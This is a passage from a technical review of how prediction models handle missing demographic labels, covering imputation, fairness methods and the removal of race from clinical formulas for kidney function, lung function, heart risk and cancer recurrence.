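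Using population proportions would do badly here. Groups with a positive prediction make up 73% of the people, so the averaged prediction is positive for everyone and wrong for 51 people, one more than with the blind model. Part of the error comes from the original model, which adds up separate effects of age and sex and so can't fit all four groups. Substitution then spreads its mistake to the other groups.

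Joren and colleagues then tested their systems on six medical datasets, holding out 20% of each for this purpose. They simulated withheld labels by guessing each person's group from similar patients (nearest-neighbour imputation). The table gives error rates for logistic regression, with the blind model's figures calculated from the gains they report.

| Task | Patients | Labels | Blind model | Recorded labels | Guessed labels | Best opt-in system |
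|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | Age, sex | 29.2% | 29.1% | 29.0% | 24.1% |
| Heart patients, eICU | 1,341 | Age, sex, race | 21.9% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% |
| Heart patients, MIMIC | 5,289 | Age, sex, race | 19.3% | 19.4% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Colon cancer | 29,211 | Age, sex | 37.1% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% |
| Lung cancer | 120,641 | Age, sex | 19.5% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 18.9% |
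| Death in intensive care | 7,797 | HIV status, age | 21.7% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Replacing every recorded label with a guess raised the error by at most 0.3 percentage points. In five of the six tasks, though, the labels had improved on the blind model by half a point or less, so there was little benefit to lose. In the last task, guessing raised the error of a different model, a regression with a separate column for each combination of HIV status and age, from 20.7% to 29.4%.

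The large improvements in the final column come mostly from fitting different models for different groups, not from opting out. For sleep apnea, letting people choose between the ordinary model and the blind one reduced the error only from 29.1% to 28.9%.

Joren and colleagues also report that guessing labels left some groups worse off than the blind model on five of the six tasks, but the published group figures can't all be right. On the last task, the model with separate columns does 7.7 points worse overall than the blind model when labels are guessed, yet the group figures show every group doing at least as well. The group figures for guessed labels are identical to those for recorded labels, which suggests a copying error.

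The rule that people who opt out should do no worse than under a blind model is a reason not to use population proportions when features reveal the group. In the invented population of 1,000 people, for example, substituting the proportions underestimates group B's risk by more than the blind model does. But the rule assumes that people want accurate predictions. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a prediction of organ failure helps decide who gets a transplant, and it also fails for many insurance customers.

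### When training and use fill the blank differently

A developer may fill blanks in the training data one way while the user fills them another way. For example, a hospital may not know what average the developer entered, or the developer may keep it secret for privacy. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, proved a limit on how much this mismatch can widen the difference between two groups' average losses:

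gap in use ≤ gap in training + K(p₀T₀ + p₁T₁).

K is the largest possible loss on one prediction, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of each group with a missing value. T₀ and T₁ measure how much the distributions of filled-in records differ between the two methods, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The theorem assumes that within each group, values are missing purely by chance.

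Jeong and colleagues were considering ordinary features, such as a medical test, but the inequality applies whichever column is blank. Suppose a tenth of group A and half of group B have no label, and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If the developer filled the blanks with 0.20 and the user fills them with 0.21, the filled-in records never match, so T₀ and T₁ are both 1 and the gap could widen by up to 60 percentage points. The limit is the same if the user enters 0.90. In a linear model with a group effect of ten points, however, changing 0.20 to 0.21 moves a prediction by only a tenth of a point.

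Jeong and colleagues' theorem proves that the worst-case harm from a mismatch can occur, but it doesn't show how much harm a mismatch usually does, and their main experiments don't test mismatches. Input substitution is an extreme mismatch because the model trained only on recorded labels and then receives fractions. Output averaging avoids this mismatch because each run uses a kind of label the model has seen.

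The experiments compared filling gaps with the column's average and filling them with nearest neighbours, using several methods for training fair models. Neither was consistently better. On COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, one training method did much better with averages. On census data about income, a different method did better with averages, while another did slightly better with nearest neighbours. The paper also proves that no single way of filling gaps can guarantee both fairness and accuracy for every type of model.

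### Teaching a model the value "unknown"

A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the model with some labels missing. The label input gets a third value, "unknown", alongside A and B. In each pass through the training data, the developer replaces a random share of the labels with "unknown" and leaves the features and outcomes unchanged. The model then learns to predict both with and without a label.

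In district N of the invented population, such a model would predict 20% for a member of A, 30% for a member of B and 26% for someone of unknown group. The 26% matches the blind model's prediction, not the 22% that population proportions give. Labels disappear at random, so the people marked "unknown" in N are a representative sample of the district, and 26% of them have the outcome. In effect, the developer has fitted a full model and a blind model in one network. This suits a clinic that wants the best estimate for each patient, but not an insurer that has to avoid proxy effects, because the network uses the district as a proxy for group when the label is missing.

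Leaving real blanks in the training data has a different effect. If a tenth of A and half of B withheld their labels in both districts, the 85 people without labels in N would include 75 members of B. The model would learn to predict 28.8% for people without labels in N and 12.6% for those in S. These are the best estimates for people who refuse to answer, but they use a refusal as evidence about someone's group. They would be wrong at a clinic whose form never asks for the label, because everyone there is "unknown" and the right figure for N is again 26%.

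Decision trees can do something similar without a special training procedure. With a method called "missing incorporated in attribute", the tree learns at each split whether to send missing values left or right, and can also split on whether a value is missing. Jeong and colleagues combined this method with a penalty for unequal error rates and averaged the votes of many trees. On COMPAS, their method was more accurate than the other methods at the same difference in false-negative rates, and on the census data it tied for best. On a survey of high-school students, which had real missing values, it was more accurate at larger differences, but another method got the difference closer to zero.

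Those trees were missing ordinary features, so the experiments support the technique but don't show how it works for group labels. In the survey, parents of students from under-represented minorities left 6 to 7% more values blank, and 15% more on questions about a second caregiver. A tree that splits on blanks can therefore use an unanswered question as a proxy for a student's group, even without the label.

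### How good a guessed label has to be

Proxy imputation is the most common way to fill in a missing label, and its accuracy varies widely. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tests how wrong guesses affect six methods for making models fairer. The researchers used COMPAS (7,214 defendants, with race as the label) and credit card records (30,000 clients, with sex as the label). They swapped labels at random to produce 11 levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%, and also tested guesses that were more accurate for one group than the other. A third dataset covered 736 politicians. A model predicted each politician's party from their tweets, and three existing programs guessed their sex.

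The experiments measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, a ratio that American regulators often expect to be at least 80%. When the guesses were reasonably accurate, the methods gave fairer results than the best ordinary model, with similar accuracy. The disparate impact remover, which adjusts the features until they have similar distributions in both groups, was the least sensitive to wrong guesses.

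This is encouraging for developers who lack labels, but less relevant to a user who leaves a field blank, because the guesses went into the methods for reducing bias and never into the model as an ordinary input. Only the disparate impact remover and a method that sets a cut-off for each group needed a guess at prediction time. The fairness ratio is also a form of demographic parity, so a good score doesn't mean that the predicted risks are right for either group. The article cites a recommendation from earlier work on ranking not to use guessed labels unless they are very accurate.

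When a proxy's output goes into a full model, accuracy alone is not enough to judge the proxy. The table compares three ways of guessing labels in the invented population, each right for 80% of people. Errors are in percentage points, and a plus sign means predictions are too high.

| Label used | Right in A | Right in B | Average error, A | Average error, B | Predicted cases (true: 145) | Extra squared error |
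|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is in A | 100% | 0% | 0 | −10 | 125 | 20 |
| Guess equally good for both groups | 80% | 80% | +2 | −2 | 157 | 20 |
| Guess always right for B | 75% | 100% | +2.5 | 0 | 165 | 20 |
| Population proportions | n/a | n/a | +2 | −8 | 145 | 16 |

Population proportions have the smallest squared error and give the right total, but two of the three guesses are much better for group B. Someone who mainly wants to avoid underestimating B's risk would do better with a mediocre guess than with population proportions, provided that the guess's mistakes don't fall mostly on B. Real proxies often don't meet this condition. According to the 2025 article, the surname-and-address method performs poorly for people who changed their surname after an interracial marriage.

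Guessing missing labels is even harder when some groups withhold them more often than others. In *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a network to estimate both the missing labels and each group's rate of withholding, and they keep the labels as probabilities. They report good results on image and tabular data. The multi-task insurance network also estimates probabilities for missing labels, but it uses them only in training and then applies fixed weights.

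### Models that need no label at prediction

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, present DAFH, a method that uses no demographic labels, even in training. It learns to sort people into groups by their ordinary features and fits a separate model for each group. It looks for groups whose members do better with their own model than with either a single model for everybody or another group's model.

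They tested it on five datasets, randomly splitting each one five times into 75% for training and 25% for testing. The table shows the share of correct predictions on four of the datasets with two groups.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attribute | Learned groups | Groups by protected attribute | One model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 48,842 | Race | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
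| Violent reoffending | 4,743 | Race | 81.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | Sex | 74.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | Age | 90.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |

On the fifth dataset, which covers reoffending of any kind, DAFH was right for 65.7% of people and the single model for 63.8%. The small advantage for violent reoffending could be chance, and the paper elsewhere gives a figure of 83.2% for DAFH on that task.

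Part of the improvement may come from DAFH's ability to fit more complicated patterns rather than from its approach to fairness. DAFH uses a neural network to sort people, while the single model is a plain logistic regression. Its fairness results also apply only to the groups it learns. A learned group can be satisfied with its model even if Black defendants, who are spread over both groups, get worse predictions than white defendants.

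On all four datasets, fitting a separate model to each demographic group was less accurate than fitting one model for everybody, by almost five points on the smallest dataset. An organisation that substitutes population proportions for a missing label by averaging the outputs of separate group models starts from these weaker predictions. If it has few records, it may do better with one model that takes the label as an input and can learn from both groups together.

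*FairLLaVA* (2026), which deals with assistants that combine images and language, uses demographic labels in training but not at prediction. If the training labels are missing, the paper proposes guessing them with existing software that predicts a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray. Guessing in training is less risky than guessing at prediction, because a wrong guess about one training patient only slightly affects anyone's later result. The paper also warns that differences between the best-served and worst-served subgroups vary a lot by chance, because some subgroups are small. The same caution applies to the gaps reported for FairREAD.

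### When removing demographic information creates bias

A more drastic way to do without labels is to train a network until its representation contains no information about a person's group. In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues showed that this can create new bias when groups differ in how often they have the outcome.

Suppose a condition affects 30 of 100 people in group B and 10 of 100 in group A, and a scan detects it perfectly. A classifier that follows the scan makes no errors in either group. But if the representation has to look the same in both groups, the classifier must flag equal numbers, say 20 in each. It then misses 10 of the 30 sick members of B and wrongly flags 10 healthy members of A. The true-positive rate falls to 67% in B but stays at 100% in A. In general, if a classifier flags the same share of both groups, their error rates must add up to at least the difference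 in how common the outcome is, which is 20 percentage points here.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the results below, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with fewer, which widened the difference between groups. "Full removal" means they tried to make the representation look the same in both groups. "Removal within outcomes" means they did so separately for people with and without the outcome, so that one group could still have more cases.

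| Dataset | AUC, standard | AUC, full removal | Equalized-odds gap, standard | Gap, full removal | Gap, removal within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
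| X-rays, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Full removal brought the groups' rates of positive predictions within 5 points of each other on every task. But it widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets, including a sixfold increase on the Dutch data. The gap shrank on the fifth, COMPAS, and on both X-ray tasks. Parikh and colleagues think that standard networks encode more demographic information than they need, so removing some of it can help. No method removed all the demographic information, and another model could still predict the sex of X-ray patients with an AUC of about 0.63.

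The X-ray results look worse by another measure. For each group, Parikh and colleagues subtracted the average predicted risk from the actual rate, then compared the two differences. For edema, these differences were 1 percentage point apart under standard training and 10 points apart after full removal. Using population proportions can create the same kind of gap, which is also 10 points in the invented population.

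Removal within outcomes is the stronger alternative to substitution. It reduced the equalized-odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where the method had fewer than 80 records for one group, and it lowered the AUC by at most 0.03. The benefit persisted when Parikh and colleagues trained on data in which the outcome was equally common in both groups and then tested on data in which the groups' outcome rates were increasingly different. The equalized-odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 in these tests.

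A clinic with a blank field could use such a network without filling anything in, because only training requires labels. However, the predictions would be less well calibrated than the standard network's. For edema, the gap between actual and predicted risk differed by 7 points between the groups, so a doctor who reads the score as a patient's own risk would be misled more often than with the standard network.

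## Medical formulas that stopped using race or often lack it

The FairREAD paper reports no test of its chest X-ray model on patients whose demographic labels were missing, but simpler medical formulas have gone without race for years. Since about 2020, hospitals, laboratories and developers have been removing race from several American formulas. Some scored everyone as a member of the majority group, some refitted the formula without race, and some averaged the groups' predictions. They did this mostly because they objected to using race in medicine, not because the data were missing, but each method can also be used to fill a blank field, so the results show how each one affects patients.

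### Three versions of the kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. To measure it directly, clinicians give the patient a tracer and track how fast the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. An estimate below 60 generally counts as chronic kidney disease.

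In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published an equation that estimated GFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. Black participants in its studies had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR, so the equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.16. Some hospitals later dropped the multiplier, which gave Black patients the same estimate as non-Black patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. The group then fitted a new equation to the same data without race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared all three versions with measured GFR in 4,050 people who were not in that data, 579 of them Black. A plus sign in the table means the estimate is too high.

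| Equation | What replaces the label | Median error, Black patients | Median error, non-Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | Nothing, it uses the true label | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, everyone scored as non-Black | The majority group | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | A blind model | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

Scoring everyone as non-Black puts all the resulting error on Black patients. Refitting the equation splits the error between the groups but leaves the gap between their errors the same, as the group-error formula predicts. Inker and colleagues checked this by reweighting the data used for fitting, so that Black participants counted for anything from 0% to 100% of it. The reweighting changed each group's error but not the gap.

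The gaps between groups are more reliable than the errors for each group. When the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation with race gave accurate estimates for Black patients and estimates that were too low for everyone else, but the gap between the two groups' errors stayed the same.

For a single patient, these errors are small compared with the ordinary imprecision of the test. With each equation, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value, but that range allows an error of 18 units at a GFR of 60. All three equations also put roughly a third or more of patients in the wrong stage of kidney function. But ordinary imprecision goes in both directions, while a missing label shifts the estimates for most of a group in the same direction.

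### The blended coefficient

Although the 2021 equation is a blind model, it gives almost the same results as substitution. Removing the multiplier lowers the median error for Black patients by 10.8 units, from +3.7 to −7.1. In the fitting data, 31.5% of participants were Black. Adding 31.5% of the multiplier's effect, or 3.4 units, to everyone's estimate would make estimates about 3.7 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others, close to the 2021 equation's errors of 3.6 and 3.9 in the table. Creatinine, age and sex are evidently weak predictors of race, so the blind model's weights stay near the overall share of Black participants.

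That 31.5% reflects which studies the researchers pooled, and is more than twice the Black share of the US population. Using a national weight of 12% would make estimates about 6 units too low for Black patients and about 2 units too high for others. These estimates would be less accurate for Black patients than those from the equation now in use, and more accurate for everyone else.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a task force on race in kidney testing. Its interim report, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021), lists 26 possible approaches. One is a "blended" estimate for all patients, with a single coefficient weighted by the percentage of African Americans "in the specific population". Another is a blend for tests that also use cystatin C, a substance the kidneys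 filter from the blood.

The task force eventually chose the refitted equation. The interim report came out before that decision and doesn't include a verdict on the blend, but its criteria suggest why the task force didn't choose it. The task force wanted every laboratory in the country to report results the same way, and a coefficient tied to the local population would give two patients with identical blood tests different scores in different cities. A national percentage would solve that problem, but the blend would still contain a race coefficient, and the two organisations had asked in March 2021 for equations that don't use race. Titus adds in *CAP Today*, a magazine for pathologists, that the task force wanted equations developed in diverse populations. Of 12 approaches without race, seven came from data with no Black participants.

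Diao and colleagues tested blending the two race-specific results on a nationally representative sample, according to Newswise's *Study Compares Strategies to Eliminate Race-Based Adjustments in Estimates of Kidney Function*. They tried equal weights, population weights of 88% and 12%, and all the weight on one group. As blending or removal went further, estimates fell and more patients changed disease stage.

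The choice of weights can change whether a patient's result counts as kidney disease. Suppose the 2009 equation gives a Black patient an estimate of 68. Without the multiplier, the estimate is 58.6, which counts as kidney disease. Equal weights raise it to 63.3, which doesn't, while population weights raise it to 59.7, which still does. Entering 0.12 in the race column instead of averaging the two outputs makes almost no difference here, since the multiplier becomes 1.018 instead of 1.019.

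### What laboratories do when nobody records race

Laboratories had to deal with missing race labels long before this debate. Labcorp notes in *Assessment of a new race-free CKD-EPI 2021cr equation* that its test request form doesn't record race. Delgado and colleagues report that almost all American laboratories printed two estimates, one for African Americans and one for everyone else. Output averaging also starts with one run per group, but it then averages the results, whereas these laboratories left the doctor to pick one. That works well if the doctor knows how the patient identifies, but badly if the doctor guesses.

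According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the federation of European laboratories supports using the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients because Black people make up a smaller share of European populations. This smaller share keeps the average error low but doesn't reduce the error for individual Black patients. Their error may be smaller than in the United States, since Inker and colleagues cite research on African Europeans that supports a lower multiplier for them.

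### Who gains and who loses a diagnosis

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated in 2021 that dropping the multiplier would classify another 981,038 Black adults as having kidney disease, raising the proportion from 5.8% to 10.4%. The 2021 equation mostly has the opposite effect on non-Black adults. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that it would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million of them.

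Inker and colleagues point out that a lower estimate of kidney function could bring Black patients earlier treatment, but could also lead doctors to withhold drugs they avoid when kidney function is poor. For non-Black patients, a higher estimate could delay a diagnosis or expose them to drugs that their kidneys can't handle.

The strongest argument against the multiplier is that it delays access to transplants. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) followed Black patients with kidney disease until their estimated GFR fell below 20, the level at which they could qualify for a transplant. Without the multiplier, their estimates fell below that level a median of 1.9 years sooner. In this study, estimates with the multiplier were also higher than measured GFR near that level, so some of the delay was unjustified.

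An earlier study of the same cohort had found the equation more accurate with the multiplier across the whole range of kidney function. Both findings can be true because an equation may be right on average and wrong at the one point where a decision depends on it. The equation can also err in the opposite direction. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, the largest underestimate for Black patients came from the 2009 equation without the multiplier, which was 12.3 units too low, with a wide confidence interval of 4.5 to 20.1.

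Removing race can also hide a difference that doctors need to know about. At the same estimated GFR, Black patients have had higher rates of kidney failure and death than others. AJMC's *Dual Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment* describes an analysis in which the creatinine equation without race reduced or eliminated that difference. One likely reason is that the equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so a Black patient with an estimate of 50 tends to have healthier kidneys than a white patient with the same estimate, which offsets part of the extra risk. In the same analysis, equations that combined creatinine with cystatin C preserved the difference.

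Adding cystatin C to the creatinine equation makes the estimate depend less on race. The race multiplier in the older combined equation is only 1.08, half the adjustment in the creatinine equation, so substituting another value for the race label causes roughly half as much error. In Inker and colleagues' validation data, the combined equations without race put more than 90% of estimates within 30% of measured GFR in both groups. The obstacles are cost and access. Medicare paid $18.52 for a cystatin C test in 2020 and $5.12 for creatinine, which American laboratories measure more than 250 million times a year.

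### Lung function and equal weights

Lung medicine has openly used output averaging. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The doctor compares the result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, so a higher prediction makes the patient look sicker.

In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published separate prediction equations for four ancestry groups. According to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, the 74,187 people in its data were 77.4% Caucasian, 11.1% Southeast Asian, 6.7% Northeast Asian and 4.8% African American. A fifth category, "Other", was for patients of other, mixed or unknown ancestry, and its prediction was the simple average of the four groups' predictions. A patient whose ancestry field was blank therefore got a prediction in which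 each equation, including the African American one, counted for 25%.

The race-neutral equations that followed, called GLI Global, use only age, sex and height. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that the developers fitted them to the same people but gave each record an inverse-probability weight, so that under-represented groups counted for more. If each weight were exactly the inverse of the group's share, one African American record would count as much as 16 Caucasian ones, and each group would contribute a quarter of the total. The result is still a composite of groups, and *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that "race neutral" describes how a doctor chooses the equation, not the data used to build it.

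Population shares would give different results. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) cites findings that Black people's lung function is 12% to 15% lower than white people's at the same age, sex and height. Suppose a model includes only these two groups and predicts 4.0 litres for a white person and 3.46 for a Black person. Someone who blows out 3.0 litres reaches 80% of the predicted value if the groups have equal weights, but 76% if the Black equation has a weight of 13.4%, the Black share of the US population. If the doctor treats anything below 80% as abnormal, the diagnosis depends on the weights. It would also depend on the person's race if the doctor used a separate equation for each group, since 3.0 litres is 75% of the white prediction and 87% of the Black one.

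Compared with the race-specific equations, an averaged equation makes Black patients look sicker and white patients healthier. It also predicts healthy lung volume less accurately for both groups. But doctors measure lung function to find disease, and race seems to add little to that. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) reviews evidence that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and that race-adjusted equations predict clinical events and complications after surgery no better than race-neutral ones. Race-adjusted equations may also lead doctors to underestimate lung disease in Black patients. For these reasons, the American Thoracic Society recommended GLI Global in April 2023.

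The 12% to 15% difference might partly reflect harm from polluted air and other exposures, which can affect lung function in people without symptoms. A lower reference value for a group that breathes worse air would count some of that damage as normal. Kidney equations estimate the quantity doctors want to know, so leaving out race loses useful accuracy, but lung equations predict a healthy person's result, and predicting that more accurately doesn't necessarily help the patient.

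### Blank ethnicity fields in heart-risk scores

British doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke with a calculator called QRISK, which uses ethnicity as one of its inputs. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes another study by QRISK's lead developer, Julia Hippisley-Cox, which used more than nine million patient records. More than 85% of those patients either reported being white or did not report their ethnicity.

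Putting those two kinds of patient in one category lets a developer keep records with blanks, and the resulting calculator will score a blank as white. This defaults to the majority, and it has the added problem that people who left the field blank alter the majority's predictions. Suppose that in the invented population of 1,000 people, a tenth of group A and half of group B withhold their labels, and the developer creates a category called "A or not stated". In district N, this category contains 100 members of A and 75 of B, and its average risk is 24.3%. That is 4.3 points too high for people who reported belonging to A, and 4.5 points too low for those who left the field blank, whose average risk is 28.8%.

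Few developers check for such errors. Rountree and colleagues reviewed 45 widely cited papers on predicting heart disease and COVID-19 outcomes, and none used a fairness measure. One of the COVID-19 papers had no data on race and assumed everyone was white.

Sometimes a patient's race or ethnicity is known, but the model has no version for it. The Pooled Cohort Equations, an American heart-risk formula, have versions for Black and white patients but none for Hispanic, Asian or Native American patients. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, raise this as a concern about whom the formula suits. They also criticize its developers for excluding people with missing data, and recommend multiple imputation instead. That advice applies to fitting a model and doesn't carry over directly to a new patient,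 because developers can use past patients' outcomes to help fill the gaps, while a new patient's outcome is still unknown.

The kidney equation illustrates how the usual ways of filling in a missing race value affect a new patient's estimate. Entering zero removes the multiplier, which makes estimates 7.1 units too low for Black patients and leaves others unaffected. Entering the population average makes estimates about 6 units too low for Black patients and about 2 units too high for others. Predicting race from the equation's other inputs would give nearly the same result as the average, since age, sex and creatinine are weak predictors of race. A hospital could do better only by using outside evidence, such as names and addresses, or by asking the patient.

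### Cancer recurrence with and without race

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied the effects of leaving race out of a model. They used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. One model ignored race and ethnicity. Another included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.

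The table shows what happens if doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. Khor and colleagues chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Net benefit combines both kinds of error into a percentage of the best achievable score.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
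| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, model without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, model with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, model without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
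| Net benefit, model with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit, monitoring everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer on several measures. The calibration results support this conclusion. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Including race brought the calibration slope for Black patients from 1.51 to 1.09, close to the ideal value of 1. Adding a constant for each group couldn't have changed the slope much, so the improvement probably came from letting the effect of race vary with stage.

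The case for including race is weaker for decisions. Multiplying the error rates by the number of recurrences in each group gives about 34 missed recurrences under either model. Including race leads to about ten fewer misses among minority patients and ten more among white patients. It also causes about 65 more false alarms, which is why its total net benefit is slightly lower, at 64.6% against 65.4%. Black patients do slightly worse with the model that uses race, and Hispanic patients would do best if doctors ignored both models and monitored everyone. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, since only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence.

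The researchers also fitted a separate model for each group, and a single model in which race could change the effect of every other feature. Both approaches ranked patients less accurately than the model without race, and accuracy fell more for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients. With the second approach, the calibration slope for Asian patients fell to 0.58, a sign that the model had fitted chance patterns in a small group.

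### The dispute over race in clinical models

Critics of using race in medicine mainly object that it is a poor stand-in for the causes of disease. Siddique and colleagues write that racial categories are too broad, that they don't fit people of mixed background, and that their use encourages the false belief that race is biological. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports similar concerns about multiracial patients in the kidney debate. For a patient with one Black parent, the 2009 equation allowed only a multiplier of 1.16 or no multiplier. The reasons for the multiplier are also unclear. Delgado and colleagues report that creatinine rises with the proportion of African ancestry, but that nobody had yet studied how ancestry relates to measured GFR.

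Defenders of using race reply that a formula can be useful without explaining anything. Williams points out that the original kidney equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. Inker and colleagues' figures partly support this, since the gap in error between the groups was 3.2 units with race and 7.6 without. On this view, a formula without race applies the same calculation to everyone but leads to unequal treatment.

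Specialists haven't settled whether medical formulas should use race. Siddique and colleagues asked a panel to rate questions for judging clinical models, and nine people answered. The question of whether a model avoided using race as a proxy for something that a developer could measure better scored an average of 7.5 out of 10, but its ratings varied more than those of any other question. The American Society of Transplantation endorsed the removal of race from kidney equations in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*. After a July 2025 board meeting, it now labels that statement "for historical reference only", without saying whether its position has changed.

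The evidence favors including race in some formulas and leaving it out of others. Race improves estimates of kidney function from creatinine alone, but seems to add nothing to predictions of illness from lung tests. For bowel cancer, it improves predictions for some groups but not others. Removing race works best when developers replace it with a better measurement, such as cystatin C for kidney function. Averaging over race does not supply the missing information.

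### When an error changes the treatment

An error in a patient's predicted risk matters only if it changes what the doctor does. Anderson and colleagues examined this with the urinary-infection calculator described earlier. Replacing race changed many decisions about catheters but hardly affected average expected utility.

This is partly because treatment involves two decisions. If the first model predicts a risk of at least 2%, the doctor takes a urine sample with a catheter. A second model then combines the laboratory result with the child's other features, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics if the new predicted risk is at least 5%. When the first model overestimates a child's risk, the urine test will usually prevent needless antibiotics, although the child still has an unpleasant procedure. But if the model underestimates the risk and the child isn't tested, nothing corrects the mistake.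 Using population proportions for a missing label is therefore safer when it errs towards more testing.

Anderson and colleagues also compared expected utility between Black and other children. The difference shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068 after the calculator dropped race, but they judged the improvement statistically insignificant (p = 0.437). That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the improvement is three times its standard deviation. Their utilities are also based on what patients or insurers might pay, so they include a child's pain only to the extent that it affects those payments.

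An intermediate version of the calculator, from 2020, kept race in the model but alerted the doctor whenever race alone had raised a child's estimated risk above the threshold. A clinic that doesn't know a patient's race could do much the same by running the model once for each group and comparing the decisions. With the 2009 kidney equation and a threshold of 60, the decision depends on race only when the estimate without the multiplier is between 51.7 and 60. In that range, the doctor can ask the patient or order a cystatin C test. Otherwise, the clinic can leave the field blank.
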